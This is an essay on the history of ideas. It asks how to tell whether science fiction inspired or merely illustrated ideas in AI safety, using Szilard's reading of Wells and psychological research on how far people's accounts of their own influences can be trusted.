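# Science fiction as a source of ideas in AI safety, and how to tell inspiration from illustration

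## What it means for a story to be the source of an idea

Novelists were describing machines that escape their makers' control long before any researcher worked on the problem. Researchers now take words from novels, retell films in lectures, and sometimes name a favourite author as the person who first interested them in it. Science fiction may have supplied some of the field's ideas, but in other cases the researcher already had the idea and picked a story to explain it, took only a word, or never came across the story. A critic who dismisses a warning about AI as "just science fiction" and an admirer who credits a novelist with foresight both rely on a claim about where an idea came from, and that claim needs evidence about particular people and books.

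AI safety is research and policy that aim to prevent harm from AI systems, including systems that people cannot control. The field's scope is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers work on bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. They also observe that people in the field often talk as if it concerned only catastrophes caused by future systems. The technical work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, tracing the computations inside them, and finding ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. Researchers also do more speculative work on whether an advanced system's goals might conflict with human interests, and stories come up most often in this work.

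### Five relations between a story and an idea

The term "influence" is too broad to be useful, so it helps to distinguish five ways a work of fiction can be related to an idea.

A story inspires an idea when it helps someone come up with the idea, which without the story would have come later, differently or not at all. For example, the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard wrote to H. G. Wells in 1932 that reading *The War of the Worlds* at sixteen had turned him towards his life's work.

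Illustration means using a story to explain an idea that came from elsewhere. For example, the mathematician Norbert Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a charm grants wishes literally, with disastrous results, to explain what a machine might do if given a carelessly worded order.

Contrast means citing a work to say what an idea or system is not. Researchers often bring up *The Terminator* to say that they are not worried about robots that hate people.

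Naming means that a word or an image comes from the work, but the idea it labels comes from elsewhere. For example, people who call a large language model a "shoggoth" took the word from H. P. Lovecraft, who wrote before language models existed.

A story anticipates a later idea when it contains something similar but there is no evidence that it affected that idea. Korenič Tratnik (2026), in *Between science and science fiction*, points to George Griffith's novel *The Lord of Labour* (1911), which has immensely powerful explosives made of radium and helium. Nothing connects the novel with the physicists who later built a bomb.

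Each of these relations holds between a work, an idea and a person, so the same work can play different roles for different people. Asimov's robot stories might inspire an engineer who read them at school and serve as a contrast for a researcher who cites the Three Laws of Robotics as an example of how not to make a machine safe. A work's role can also change for one person, who might get an idea from a novel at fifteen and at forty use the novel to explain that idea to students.

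Inspiration and illustration are the hardest pair to tell apart because both can result in an article or lecture that presents a story alongside an idea. Writers put the story first because it is easier to follow, so its position is almost no evidence that they thought of it before the idea.

### What historians ask of a claim of influence

Historians of political thought faced this problem well before anyone raised it about AI. Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, complained that his colleagues claimed influence far too easily, and that when one book's argument reminded them of an earlier book's, they wrote as if the later author had been reminded of it too. He set three conditions for a claim of influence. The two writers' doctrines must be really similar. The later writer must have been unable to find the doctrine in any writer but the earlier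 one. And the similarity must be very unlikely to be due to chance, so that the historian can rule out that the later writer worked out the doctrine alone.

According to Skinner, some well-known claims of influence fail these conditions, including the claims that Thomas Hobbes influenced John Locke and that Lord Bolingbroke influenced Edmund Burke. In both cases, the doctrine was also available in political pamphlets of the time.

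Claims of influence rarely meet the second condition. A historian would have to know everything a person had read and heard, and show that the idea appeared only in the one book. This is hard to show because important ideas tend to appear in many places. Science fiction adds another difficulty, since novelists read scientists. If a novelist takes an idea from a popular science book and a physicist later has a similar idea, the physicist may have got it from the novel, from the popular science book, or from a colleague who had read either.

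Taken literally, the condition is also too strict. Even if Locke could have found a doctrine in a pamphlet, he might still have taken it from Hobbes. Accepting a claim of influence only when the idea had a single possible source would mean rejecting many true claims along with the false ones. It seems better to weigh the other available sources. The more of them there are, and the closer they were to the person, the weaker a resemblance to one particular novel is as evidence that the idea came from it.

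Skinner's second complaint applies even more directly to fiction. Historians who know how a doctrine turned out look for it in earlier texts and credit them with "anticipations" of it. His example is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer who made some remarks contrasting the ruler's executive role with the people's legislative role. Modern commentators debated whether Marsilius founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. But the historical argument behind that doctrine first appeared about two centuries after his death, so he could not have been contributing to it. His remarks came from Aristotle's *Politics* and had nothing to do with political liberty.

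In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the American sociologist of science Robert K. Merton used the term "adumbrationism" for the dedicated search through old texts for foreshadowings of every new idea. He distinguished three cases that adumbrationists treat as one. In the first, an earlier author made the discovery and drew its consequences, and a later author repeated it. In the second, the earlier author got part of the way. In the third, a mere adumbration, the older text only dimly resembles the later idea, and its author drew none of the consequences. Readers can see this resemblance only once the later idea exists, because only then do they know which sentence to look for.

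Science fiction gives an adumbrationist an unusual amount of material. Writers have produced thousands of stories about thinking machines with a wide range of motives and malfunctions, and many of them were trying to cover the possibilities. There is therefore a fair chance that some story contains something like whatever a researcher proposes. This makes Skinner's third condition harder to meet than it looks, because the relevant probability is that *some* story would match, and this is often very high. Merton's other work supports the same conclusion. He collected cases in which several scientists made the same discovery independently, and argued that this is the ordinary pattern in science.

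### Six tests

The working list below adapts ideas from both Skinner and Merton. The test of specific resemblance is a stricter version of Skinner's first condition, and the test of rival sources is a looser version of his second. The tests of time and access deal with some of the coincidences that concerned him in his third condition. The last test comes from the definition of inspiration as a claim about what would have happened without the work.

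| Test | What passes | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | The work was public before the person had the idea | The idea is on record before the work appeared |
| Access | A letter, citation, diary or credible statement shows that the person knew the work beforehand | There is no sign that the person knew it, or the person met it only afterwards |
| Specific resemblance | Work and idea share a mechanism, an odd assumption, a phrase or a mistake | They share only a theme, such as rebellious machines |
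| Rival sources | The other sources within the person's reach lack the shared detail | A paper, teacher or earlier book that the person knew has the same idea |
| Record made at the time | A document from the period when the idea arose connects it with the work | The only link is a memory from years later, or papers of the period name another source |
| Difference made | The person's thinking or conduct changed in a way that the work explains | The person was already on the way there, or others arrived without the work |

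Order in time and access are both necessary, so the six criteria can't simply be added up into a score. If a claim fails either of these two, the work did not inspire that person, however close the resemblance. (The work could still have reached the person second hand, through a friend who had read it, but that is a different claim and needs its own evidence.) The other four criteria are matters of degree.

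A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared truth. Two people may each conclude that a certain machine would be dangerous simply because it's true. But if both give the machine the same peculiar flaw, and nothing in the engineering calls for it, copying is the more likely explanation. Editors of ancient texts use the same reasoning when they look for shared errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from.

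Records made at the time matter because people tend to remember a discovery as tidier than it was, and because both the person and the book may be famous by the time anyone asks. Even a letter written six months after the idea shows only what the person thought about the book by then, and the idea may have begun differently.

The last test is decisive but also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what a person would have thought without reading a particular book. The evidence is nearly always indirect. If other people reached the same idea at about the same time without help from the work, the work was probably not necessary for the idea to exist. This person might still have needed it to reach the idea, or to reach it early.

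The tests also help identify the other four relations. If a person's notes contain the idea before they mention the story, the story is an illustration. If the idea shares a word with the story but has a clear source elsewhere, the relation is naming. If the story came before the idea and resembles it, but there is no evidence that the person knew of the story, it is an anticipation. Contrast is usually the easiest to recognise, because the person says outright that the idea is unlike the story.

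### The World Set Free and the nuclear chain reaction

The most quoted case of a novel leading to a discovery comes from nuclear physics. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, scientists learn to release the energy of atoms, industry is transformed, and a world war follows in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on the great cities. In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had read the novel, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both the power reactor and the real bomb. Korenič Tratnik writes that one can directly trace the influence of Wells's work on physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, and on Szilard above all.

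Szilard's fullest account is in *England 1933*, a draft chapter of his reminiscences marked 1960. He writes that he read the book in Berlin in 1932 and that it made a very great impression on him, but he took it as fiction, and it "didn't start me thinking" about whether such things could happen. He was not working in nuclear physics then. That year he also talked with Otto Mandl, a timber merchant who had acquired the German rights to Wells's books. Mandl believed that mankind could escape its endless wars only through some heroic enterprise, such as leaving the earth. Szilard replied that if he ever came to agree, he would go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system.

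On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms were moonshine. Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech in London and thought about it as he walked around the city. He stopped at a red light near Southampton Row, and as he crossed on the green it occurred to him that there might be an element that a neutron could split and that would emit two neutrons for each one it absorbed. A large enough mass of that element would sustain a chain reaction.

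Experimenters in 1933 broke up nuclei by firing particles at them. Most missed, and the apparatus used far more energy than the few hits released. Szilard's scheme answered Rutherford because each hit supplies the projectiles for the next. One neutron gives two, two give four, and after *n* steps there are 2ⁿ. Eighty doublings give about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a few hundred grams of a heavy metal. The mass has to be large because in a small lump too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything.

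The novel clearly came first, by nineteen years, and it is nearly as clear that Szilard had read it before he had the idea. He later said that he read it in 1932, but the earliest document showing that he knew the book is a letter of March 1934, half a year after the walk in London. There is no good reason to doubt him. According to Korenič Tratnik, he had read Wells since his youth and had met him in London in 1929. Wells was also in the news at the time of the walk. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that a new Wells novel, *The Shape of Things to Come*, had just come out.

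The novel only partly resembles Szilard's idea. Both have atomic energy on an industrial scale and then bombs, and the mechanisms are somewhat alike. Wells's bombs are lumps of an invented element, Carolinum, with a coating that sets off radioactivity in the outer layer. This frees more of the triggering substance, so the process spreads through the whole lump in a kind of self-sustaining reaction. But the reaction involves no doubling, no minimum mass, and no neutrons, which nobody discovered until 1932. A Carolinum bomb burns where it falls, giving up half its energy in seventeen days, rather than exploding at once. The book doesn't contain the part of Szilard's idea that was new to physics, in which one neutron goes in and two come out.

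That part has better sources elsewhere. James Chadwick had identified the neutron in Cambridge the year before, and since it has no electric charge, a nucleus does not repel it. Chemists already knew of chain reactions, in which one molecular event sets off the next, and Szilard had a close friend in Michael Polanyi, who ran a division of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin. When no physicist would take an interest in his idea, Szilard recalled, he reflected that there was such a thing as a chain reaction in chemistry and went to see a chemist, Chaim Weizmann. His first candidate for the element was beryllium, and his reason came from published measurements of atomic masses, by which the beryllium nucleus seemed heavy enough to fall apart. (One of the measurements, the mass of helium, turned out to be wrong.)

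A physicist in London in 1933 could have heard of the general prospect of atomic power without reading the novel. Wells himself got it from the chemist Frederick Soddy, whose *Interpretation of Radium* (1909) he acknowledged in the novel's dedication. Rutherford remarked in the speech that people had talked a lot of nonsense about transmutation, so the hope was common enough by then for him to think it worth attacking.

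On 17 March 1934, Szilard sent a few pages of Wells to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of the British General Electric Company, to read for pleasure (Szilard's correspondence with the General Electric Company, 1934). In the accompanying letter, he recommended three paragraphs from the chapter on the new source of energy and remarked how strange it was that Wells had written them in 1914. He said all this was of course "moonshine", using Rutherford's word, but he had reason to believe that writers might forecast industrial applications better than scientists. The physicists had conclusive arguments against new sources of energy, but he thought they might "miss the point".

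The letter is good evidence that Szilard connected the novel with his own project within months of having the idea, but not that the novel gave him the idea, which he does not claim. He was using the novel as an illustration, because a few pages by a famous author were an easy way to start interesting a businessman in a technology that did not exist. Later that year, when he argued physics with the company's research laboratories over a related proposal for making artificial radioactive substances, he cited as evidence the work of Enrico Fermi and of Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, along with publications from the Cambridge, Paris and Rome laboratories, and did not mention Wells.

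The letter also differs from the reminiscences in its judgment of the book. In 1934 Szilard told Hirst that, apart from the passages on energy, the book was rather boring. In the 1960 draft he described everything up to the founding of the world government as "exceedingly vivid and realistic", a part of the book that includes the war and the atomic bombs. He may have been tactful with Hirst, or reluctant to bring up bombs while asking about industrial power. The war chapters may also have grown more vivid in his memory after Hiroshima.

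Szilard came close to saying that Wells's novel made no difference to his idea of the chain reaction itself. He attributed the idea to his irritation with Rutherford, even though crediting the novel would have made a better story. As far as anyone knows, others reached the idea without Wells. In his Nobel lecture of December 1935, Frédéric Joliot spoke of explosive transmutations that would spread as chemical chain reactions do, and he could hardly have taken this from Szilard, whose patent was secret. After fission was discovered at the end of 1938, several groups saw within weeks that a chain reaction might be possible.

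Still, having recently read a vivid novel about atomic power might have made Szilard readier than most to suspect that Rutherford was wrong. Plenty of people read Rutherford's remark and moved on, but Szilard spent months on it. In *England 1933*, he says he thought no more about the talk with Mandl or about Wells's book "until" he found himself in London at the time of the British Association meeting. Read strictly, that means he did think of the book again then. Korenič Tratnik goes further, claiming that Szilard returned to the novel as a physicist and that this led to his breakthrough. The reminiscences do not support this, since Szilard describes reading a newspaper before the breakthrough, not the novel. Korenič Tratnik also links Szilard's thoughts about atomic power and travel to other solar systems with the 1929 meeting with Wells, but in the draft they come up in the conversation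 with Mandl three years later.

There is a much better case that Wells inspired Szilard's decision to keep his patent secret, which popular versions of the story tend to leave out. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in the spring of 1934. Korenič Tratnik calls it a patent on nuclear fission, but nobody knew of fission for another four years, and the specification relied on beryllium, carbon and a hypothetical doubled neutron. Szilard did not want the patent published. He says he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells", so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, and it stayed secret until 1949. Wells's novel described what cities would look like after a war with such weapons, which the physics papers did not, and Szilard names it as his reason for taking an unusual step that he would otherwise have had less reason to take. When he heard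 in January 1939 that uranium splits, his first thought, by his own account in *America 1938 through November 1940*, the next chapter of the draft, was "H.G. Wells, here we come!"

Even this is uncertain. The evidence is again a memory from long afterwards, and the one letter from the period mentions industry but not weapons. Szilard also expected the worst of Hitler and had lived in Berlin with two packed suitcases until the Reichstag fire, so he might have hidden the patent without having read any fiction. But the resemblance is close, the other possible sources are weaker than they are for the physics, and he did keep the patent secret, which needs some explanation.

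*The World Set Free* played different roles in different parts of what Szilard thought and did. It probably did not inspire the idea of a neutron chain reaction, because the novel lacks the distinctive part of that idea, the physics was available elsewhere, and Szilard denied that the book had started him thinking. It may have made him readier to doubt Rutherford, but nothing written at the time shows that. It probably helped inspire his conviction that the discovery was dangerous and had to be kept from the public. In his letter to Hirst, he used the novel as an illustration. The novel also supplied the name "atomic bomb", which is used even by people who have never read it.

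## How far authors' own accounts can be trusted

Much of the evidence that a story inspired an idea is what the person who had the idea said years later, in a memoir, an interview or an answer after a lecture. Szilard's reminiscences are an example. Historians need such accounts because nobody else could know what he was reading and thinking in 1933, but psychologists have found several ways honest people get them wrong. People misjudge what caused their own judgments, remember other people's ideas as their own, and pick up claims from stories that they later believe they knew all along. They may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down a story's influence. These errors can hide a real debt to fiction or create a false one, so discounting every account by the same amount isn't enough.

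### Explaining one's own judgments

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for their reasons, people look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and report that.

One experiment they discuss concerns how people get ideas. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Some solutions came easily, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier asked for another. Most people could not find the hardest solution alone. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who was wandering around the room, casually set one of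 the cords moving. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

Maier then asked how they had got the idea. Some said it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may not have remembered its effect. Maier had another cue, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. He showed it to some people before giving them the real hint, and all of them credited the useless cue and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

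A novel might influence a researcher without her noticing, as the hint did, or it might be memorable and obviously relevant but contribute nothing, like the twirling weight. People who collect stories of discovery also have reason to be cautious about detailed accounts, because the professor's answer was more detailed than the others and still left out the hint.

Nisbett and Wilson ran their own experiments to see whether the problem was more general. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The pair "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers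 used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but these reports matched the real effects poorly. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

In another of their experiments, 152 students read a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, some without a description of the baby, and some without either. Neither passage made any detectable difference to how moving the students found the selection, but 86% of those who had read about the crib said that the description had increased the impact. The experimenters also showed students the passages missing from their versions and asked what difference these would have made. The students'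 predictions were extremely close to what those who had read the passages reported.

The match between the two groups is the most worrying result for anyone relying on testimony, because the students who had read the passages told the experimenters nothing that the others could not have guessed. A roboticist who says that robot novels shaped her thinking may be remembering something, or she may be making the same guess a visitor would make after seeing the novels on her shelf.

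This work can show only so much, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong (although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports). They accepted that some subjects may have denied a cause to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right to name a different cause as the more important one. For example, a student whose mother used Tide may well have named it partly for that reason. Nisbett and Wilson also found one case of reasonable accuracy, in which most people who watched a badly focused film correctly said that the focus had not affected their ratings of it. They thought people's reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A novel about intelligent machines is a noticeable and plausible cause of ideas about them, so a researcher who was inspired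 by one has a fair chance of saying so. The same plausibility might lead other researchers to credit a novel that didn't inspire them.

In another of these experiments, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the conclusions that others have drawn from this result. It argues that the experiment concerns the causes of a decision rather than the process of deciding, which people might still be able to observe. If so, some of an author's statements about an idea deserve more trust than others. "I was thinking about Rutherford's speech when I crossed the road" reports a thought, while "the novel gave me the idea" is a theory about a cause, and an author can easily be right about the thought and wrong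 about the cause. "I had read the novel by then" is an ordinary fact about the past, which a library record or a letter could confirm. Of the six tests, an author's memory is therefore most useful for establishing access to the work and least useful for establishing what difference the work made.

### Other people's ideas remembered as one's own

*Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, defines cryptomnesia, or inadvertent plagiarism, as claiming another person's idea as one's own with no memory of having come across it before. An author who took an idea from a story and then forgot the story couldn't acknowledge the debt.

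Alan Brown and Dana Murphy, of Southern Methodist University, studied cryptomnesia in the laboratory in 1989. According to The Marginalian (2014), groups of four students took turns naming examples of categories. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and finally to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that participants presented other people's ideas as their own in 3 to 9 per cent of cases.

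This range depends on the task Brown and Murphy used and is not a general rate at which people steal ideas. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy's participants had to recall as many answers as they had originally given. Someone who had given four and could remember only three still had to write down a fourth, and might have written one he knew was not his. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people who took turns with a "computer partner" on word-search puzzles plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had.

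The 2013 review favours source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from, as the explanation. On this account, people who remember an idea don't always remember who thought of it, so they judge from clues that can mislead them, such as how much work they remember putting in. In *The Eureka Error*, Preston and Wegner had pairs of people take turns solving anagrams while doing something physically tiring, such as squeezing a handgrip. People claimed their partner's answers as their own more often when they had been straining hard during the problem and the strain eased as the solution appeared. They apparently mistook the physical effort for mental effort.

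Working on someone else's idea also makes people more likely to remember it as their own. In the experiments in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, people produced solutions to problems, then imagined or improved the ideas from that session. When they tried to recall their own ideas a week later, having improved ideas doubled the rate at which they claimed other people's. The effect was the same whether they had improved the ideas for their own use or for an older adult's. A researcher who gets a vague idea from a novel will usually spend years making it precise. By then most of the idea will be her own work, and she may remember all of it as hers.

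People also make the opposite mistake of crediting their own ideas to someone else, although psychologists took much longer to look for it. Brown and Murphy's method could detect only people claiming others' ideas. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of people name members of categories such as fruit and sports, and later asked them to list their own answers in one column and their partner's in another. Nineteen people finished the experiment. After a day, they had put 9.4% of their partner's answers in their own column and 6.3% of their own answers in their partner's. After a week, the figures were 22.1% and 17.2%. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically reliable. In another experiment, people listed only their own answers or only their partner's, and answers from the wrong person made up about twice as large a share of the lists meant for the partner's answers.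 People remember more of their own answers, so they have more of them to put in the wrong list.

A researcher could credit a novelist with a thought she had herself while reading the novel. Hollins and colleagues know of no reported case of an artist or writer accidentally attributing his own work to someone else. But such cases would seldom come to light, because people who receive too much credit have little reason to complain.

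All these experiments are very different from a scientist remembering a novel. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes the researchers behind one set of studies with pairs as saying that people in real life rarely take turns producing answers while knowing that their memory will be tested. They add that their participants may not have cared much who first named a member of a category. A scientist is probably more careful about the source of an idea that made her career, but she also has more to lose by remembering that it was someone else's.

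### Facts picked up from stories

Cryptomnesia requires a person to forget where an idea came from. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger found a subtler error in *Learning facts from fiction* (2003). They had people read short stories containing true and false claims about the real world, then answer general-knowledge questions. (A false claim might be that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia.) Readers were more likely to answer a question correctly if they had read the true claim, and more likely to make the corresponding mistake if they had read a false one. When asked where their answers had come from, they sometimes believed they had known a false claim before the experiment, even when they recognised it from a story.

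The false claims are more informative than the true ones. If someone reads that Paris is the capital of France and later says she already knew it, she is probably right. But if people who have read an uncommon error repeat it more often than people who haven't, and say they knew it beforehand, many of them must be wrong about when they learned it.

Films about AI contain many claims, such as that any intelligent machine will want to survive, or that a computer becomes dangerous the moment it becomes conscious. A researcher who absorbed one of these as a child may now regard it as common sense. She would not name a film as the source, because the belief doesn't seem to her to need one. If asked whether she had seen the film, she could truthfully say yes and add that she already believed the claim.

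This does not explain every case, because some people who say they believed something before they saw it in a film are right. The experiments also concerned isolated facts, which a reader can accept without thinking, whereas an argument about AI has steps that a researcher can check. Fiction is therefore more likely to supply a researcher with an unexamined premise than with a whole argument.

### Reasons to credit or hide a story

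Authors also choose which sources to mention. In AI safety, the clearest reason to hide a fictional source is that critics dismiss ideas by calling them "science fiction". A researcher who wants sceptical readers to take a risk seriously does better to cite a journal article than a novel, even if she read the novel first. If the novelist was also an academic, like Vernor Vinge, she can call him a professor and leave out his fiction. Scientists also get credit for originality, and an idea sounds less original if it came from a novel.

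Researchers can have equally obvious reasons to claim a fictional source. Novels make better anecdotes than technical reports do, and journalists ask about them. In some laboratories, knowing science fiction also helps people fit in. The literary scholar Sarah Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, mentions a major British AI research centre with communal areas named after Isaac Asimov and Iain M. Banks. One researcher took the names as a sign that reading these authors was important. People in such a place who started reading Asimov to fit in might start naming him as an influence for the same reason.

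People who like a good story can also credit fiction with an idea that came from elsewhere. Dillon points out that Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though he is often credited with inventing it in his science fiction. She says that claims of direct influence are very rare, and that many turn out to be apocryphal or less clear-cut than they seem. She does give one example of fiction affecting what a scientist did. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying, without success, to design a space elevator, an idea from Clarke's fiction.

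Readers sometimes can't tell whether an author means what he says. The computer scientist Hector Levesque has defined AI as the study of how to make computers behave the way they do in films. McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, wondered whether this was a joke and decided that Levesque seemed quite serious. Someone else could quote the same definition as an admission that AI gets its aims from Hollywood, or as a joke about people who think so.

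A reader can allow for an author's motives by considering the audience. A remark about novels in a grant application, where it might hurt the author's chances, is better evidence of real influence than the same remark at a science fiction convention. Szilard's statement that Wells had not started him thinking deserves extra weight for the same reason, because crediting Wells would have made a better story. But a statement against one's own interest is only more likely to be sincere, and sincere people can still misremember.

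### What twenty AI researchers said about their reading

Well-known anecdotes are a poor sample of what scientists read, because people repeat the ones that involve a famous book and a famous invention. To avoid relying on them, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022), in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They combined the interviews with existing evidence and called the work a pilot study. According to McCarty, they noted a lack of empirical studies of the relationship between AI and science fiction.

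They found six areas in which literature plays a role in AI: research focus, career choice, forming communities, science communication, ethical thinking, and imagining the social futures the research might lead to. Most of these have little to do with where technical ideas come from. For example, one interviewee said Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on her wish to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in the stories. This could be true even if none of her research ideas came from Asimov.

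When interviewees talked about communicating their work, they described using films such as *The Terminator* as illustrations, or as a starting point for explaining why the films do not represent the science. On ethical thinking, one interviewee mentioned Andrei Tarkovsky's films as a place to think about minds, beyond what philosophers had written, and another mentioned *Madame Bovary*. Several of the works that mattered to these people were therefore not science fiction, and a survey only about robots would have missed them.

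Research focus comes closest to inspiration, and interviewees made modest claims about it. A researcher in network technology recalled that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) influenced his team's work when it came out. He said it did not give them their research ideas, but it made them think about a cooler interface. His account deserves some trust, despite coming decades later, because he says both what the novel changed and what it didn't. Someone who only wanted to tell a good story would probably have claimed more.

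Another interviewee, who worked on affective computing (systems that detect or respond to human emotions), said that Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of human behaviour. This would be hard to test, because a general understanding of people can come from almost anywhere and the books need not have left a recognisable trace in her work. She may be right, but like the students who felt sure that the messy crib had moved them, she could be mistaken about what influenced her.

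Twenty people are enough to show that literature plays a certain role for someone, but too few to show how common that role is. Even if the researchers were a random sample and none of them had ever got a technical idea from a novel, the true share of the profession who had could still be as high as about 14%, because a sample of twenty would then miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The people who agree to talk about their leisure reading may also read more than their colleagues. All of them worked in one country, and most of the stories that came up repeatedly seem to have been by white Anglo-American men. Dillon treats this as a possible barrier for people who don't share that reading, and says the six categories need testing on other groups and with other methods.

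The interviews also relied on self-report, so every error described above could affect them. Interviewees would not have mentioned stories they had forgotten, even ones that influenced their work, and questions about reading prompt people to think of books that might have mattered. More interviews of the same kind would give a better estimate of how many researchers say fiction influenced them, but would not show how many are right.

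### Counting fictional robots in papers

Counting references to science fiction in published papers avoids relying on researchers' memories. Mubin and colleagues (2019), in *Reflecting on the Presence of Science Fiction Robots in Computing Literature*, searched computing papers for well-known science fiction robots and examined the context of each appearance. Jordan and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, for terms referring to science fiction and grouped the results by research theme.

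A search for robots' names finds a paper that mentions HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, without calling it science fiction, but misses one that refers only to "robots in science fiction films". A search for terms such as "science fiction" finds the second paper but misses the first, so the two totals measure different things. Both methods have an advantage over interviews. The papers were written before anyone asked about influence, so the question could not have prompted the references to science fiction.

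Neither method measures inspiration well, because an author names a robot in a paper only if she knows it, expects readers to know it too, and has some use for it in print. An author who uses a robot to explain an idea meets all three conditions, so counts pick up illustration well, along with contrast and naming. HAL's total could therefore be large even if he never gave anyone an idea. Inspiration requires only that the author knew the work. If she got an idea from an obscure short story, she has little reason to name it, since few readers would recognise it, and she may prefer not to admit where the idea came from. A story that changed her research could therefore have a total of zero.

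The same problem affects sources that are not fiction. For *Interdisciplinary Methods in Computational Creativity*, Ady and Rice (2023) interviewed 22 researchers, most of them working on AI that uses concepts from human psychology. One said that machine-learning authors who wrote about "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones, had gradually become less aware of the concept's origins in psychology. Another recalled citing the philosopher Margaret Boden by default after senior academics complained that a definition wasn't specific enough. In a citation count, this would appear as evidence of Boden's influence, although the citation was partly meant to satisfy the academics. Many interviewees also talked about "levels" of explanation without naming a source, though the idea has a long history in philosophy and in the work of the neuroscientist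 David Marr, so a citation count would miss any influence he had on them.

Ady and Rice recommend that researchers record such choices as they make them, both when they pick a definition and when they adapt it for a machine. If researchers also recorded the novels they drew on, historians would have less need of memoirs. Counting mentions of a story can help locate such records. If a search finds the story in a paper or notes from when an idea was new, that document is worth reading closely, however many mentions the story has in total.

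### An invented example: a late memory and an early letter

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives a way to compare a memory with a document. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the story influenced the person, divided by its probability if the story did not. The numbers in this example are invented.

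Suppose a researcher had an idea that resembles one in a novel. From the resemblance and the dates alone, the odds that the novel influenced her are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Thirty years later, she tells an interviewer that the novel gave her the idea. Perhaps 60% of people in her position would say this if it were true, and 20% would say it if it were false, because they misremembered or liked the story. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Her testimony more than doubles the probability, but the novel still probably had no influence.

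Now suppose that instead of the interview we have a letter she wrote to a friend the week she had the idea, saying it came from the novel. Few people write such letters, so perhaps 30% would have written one if the influence was real and only 1% if it was not. The ratio is 30, so the odds become 30 to 4 and the probability is 30/34, or about 88%.

For the same calculation in whole numbers, suppose the novel influenced 200 of 1,000 researchers. Later, 120 of those 200 say it influenced them, but so do 160 of the other 800, so fewer than half of the people who credit the novel are right. Only 68 researchers write letters crediting it, and 60 of them are right. Of the 932 who leave no such letter, the novel influenced 140, so the lack of a letter lowers the probability of influence only from 20% to 15%. A missing document is weak evidence against influence when few people would have written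 one.

The results depend heavily on the starting odds:

| Starting odds of influence | After late testimony (ratio 3) | After a letter of the time (ratio 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 | 43% | 88% |
| 1 to 20 | 13% | 60% |

The example doesn't show how to find the numbers, which is the hardest part. No psychologist has measured how often scientists falsely credit novels. Laboratory rates of cryptomnesia can't be used instead, because they come from people recalling words and puzzle answers. The starting odds should depend on how closely the idea resembles the novel and what other sources the person had, and historians will disagree about both.

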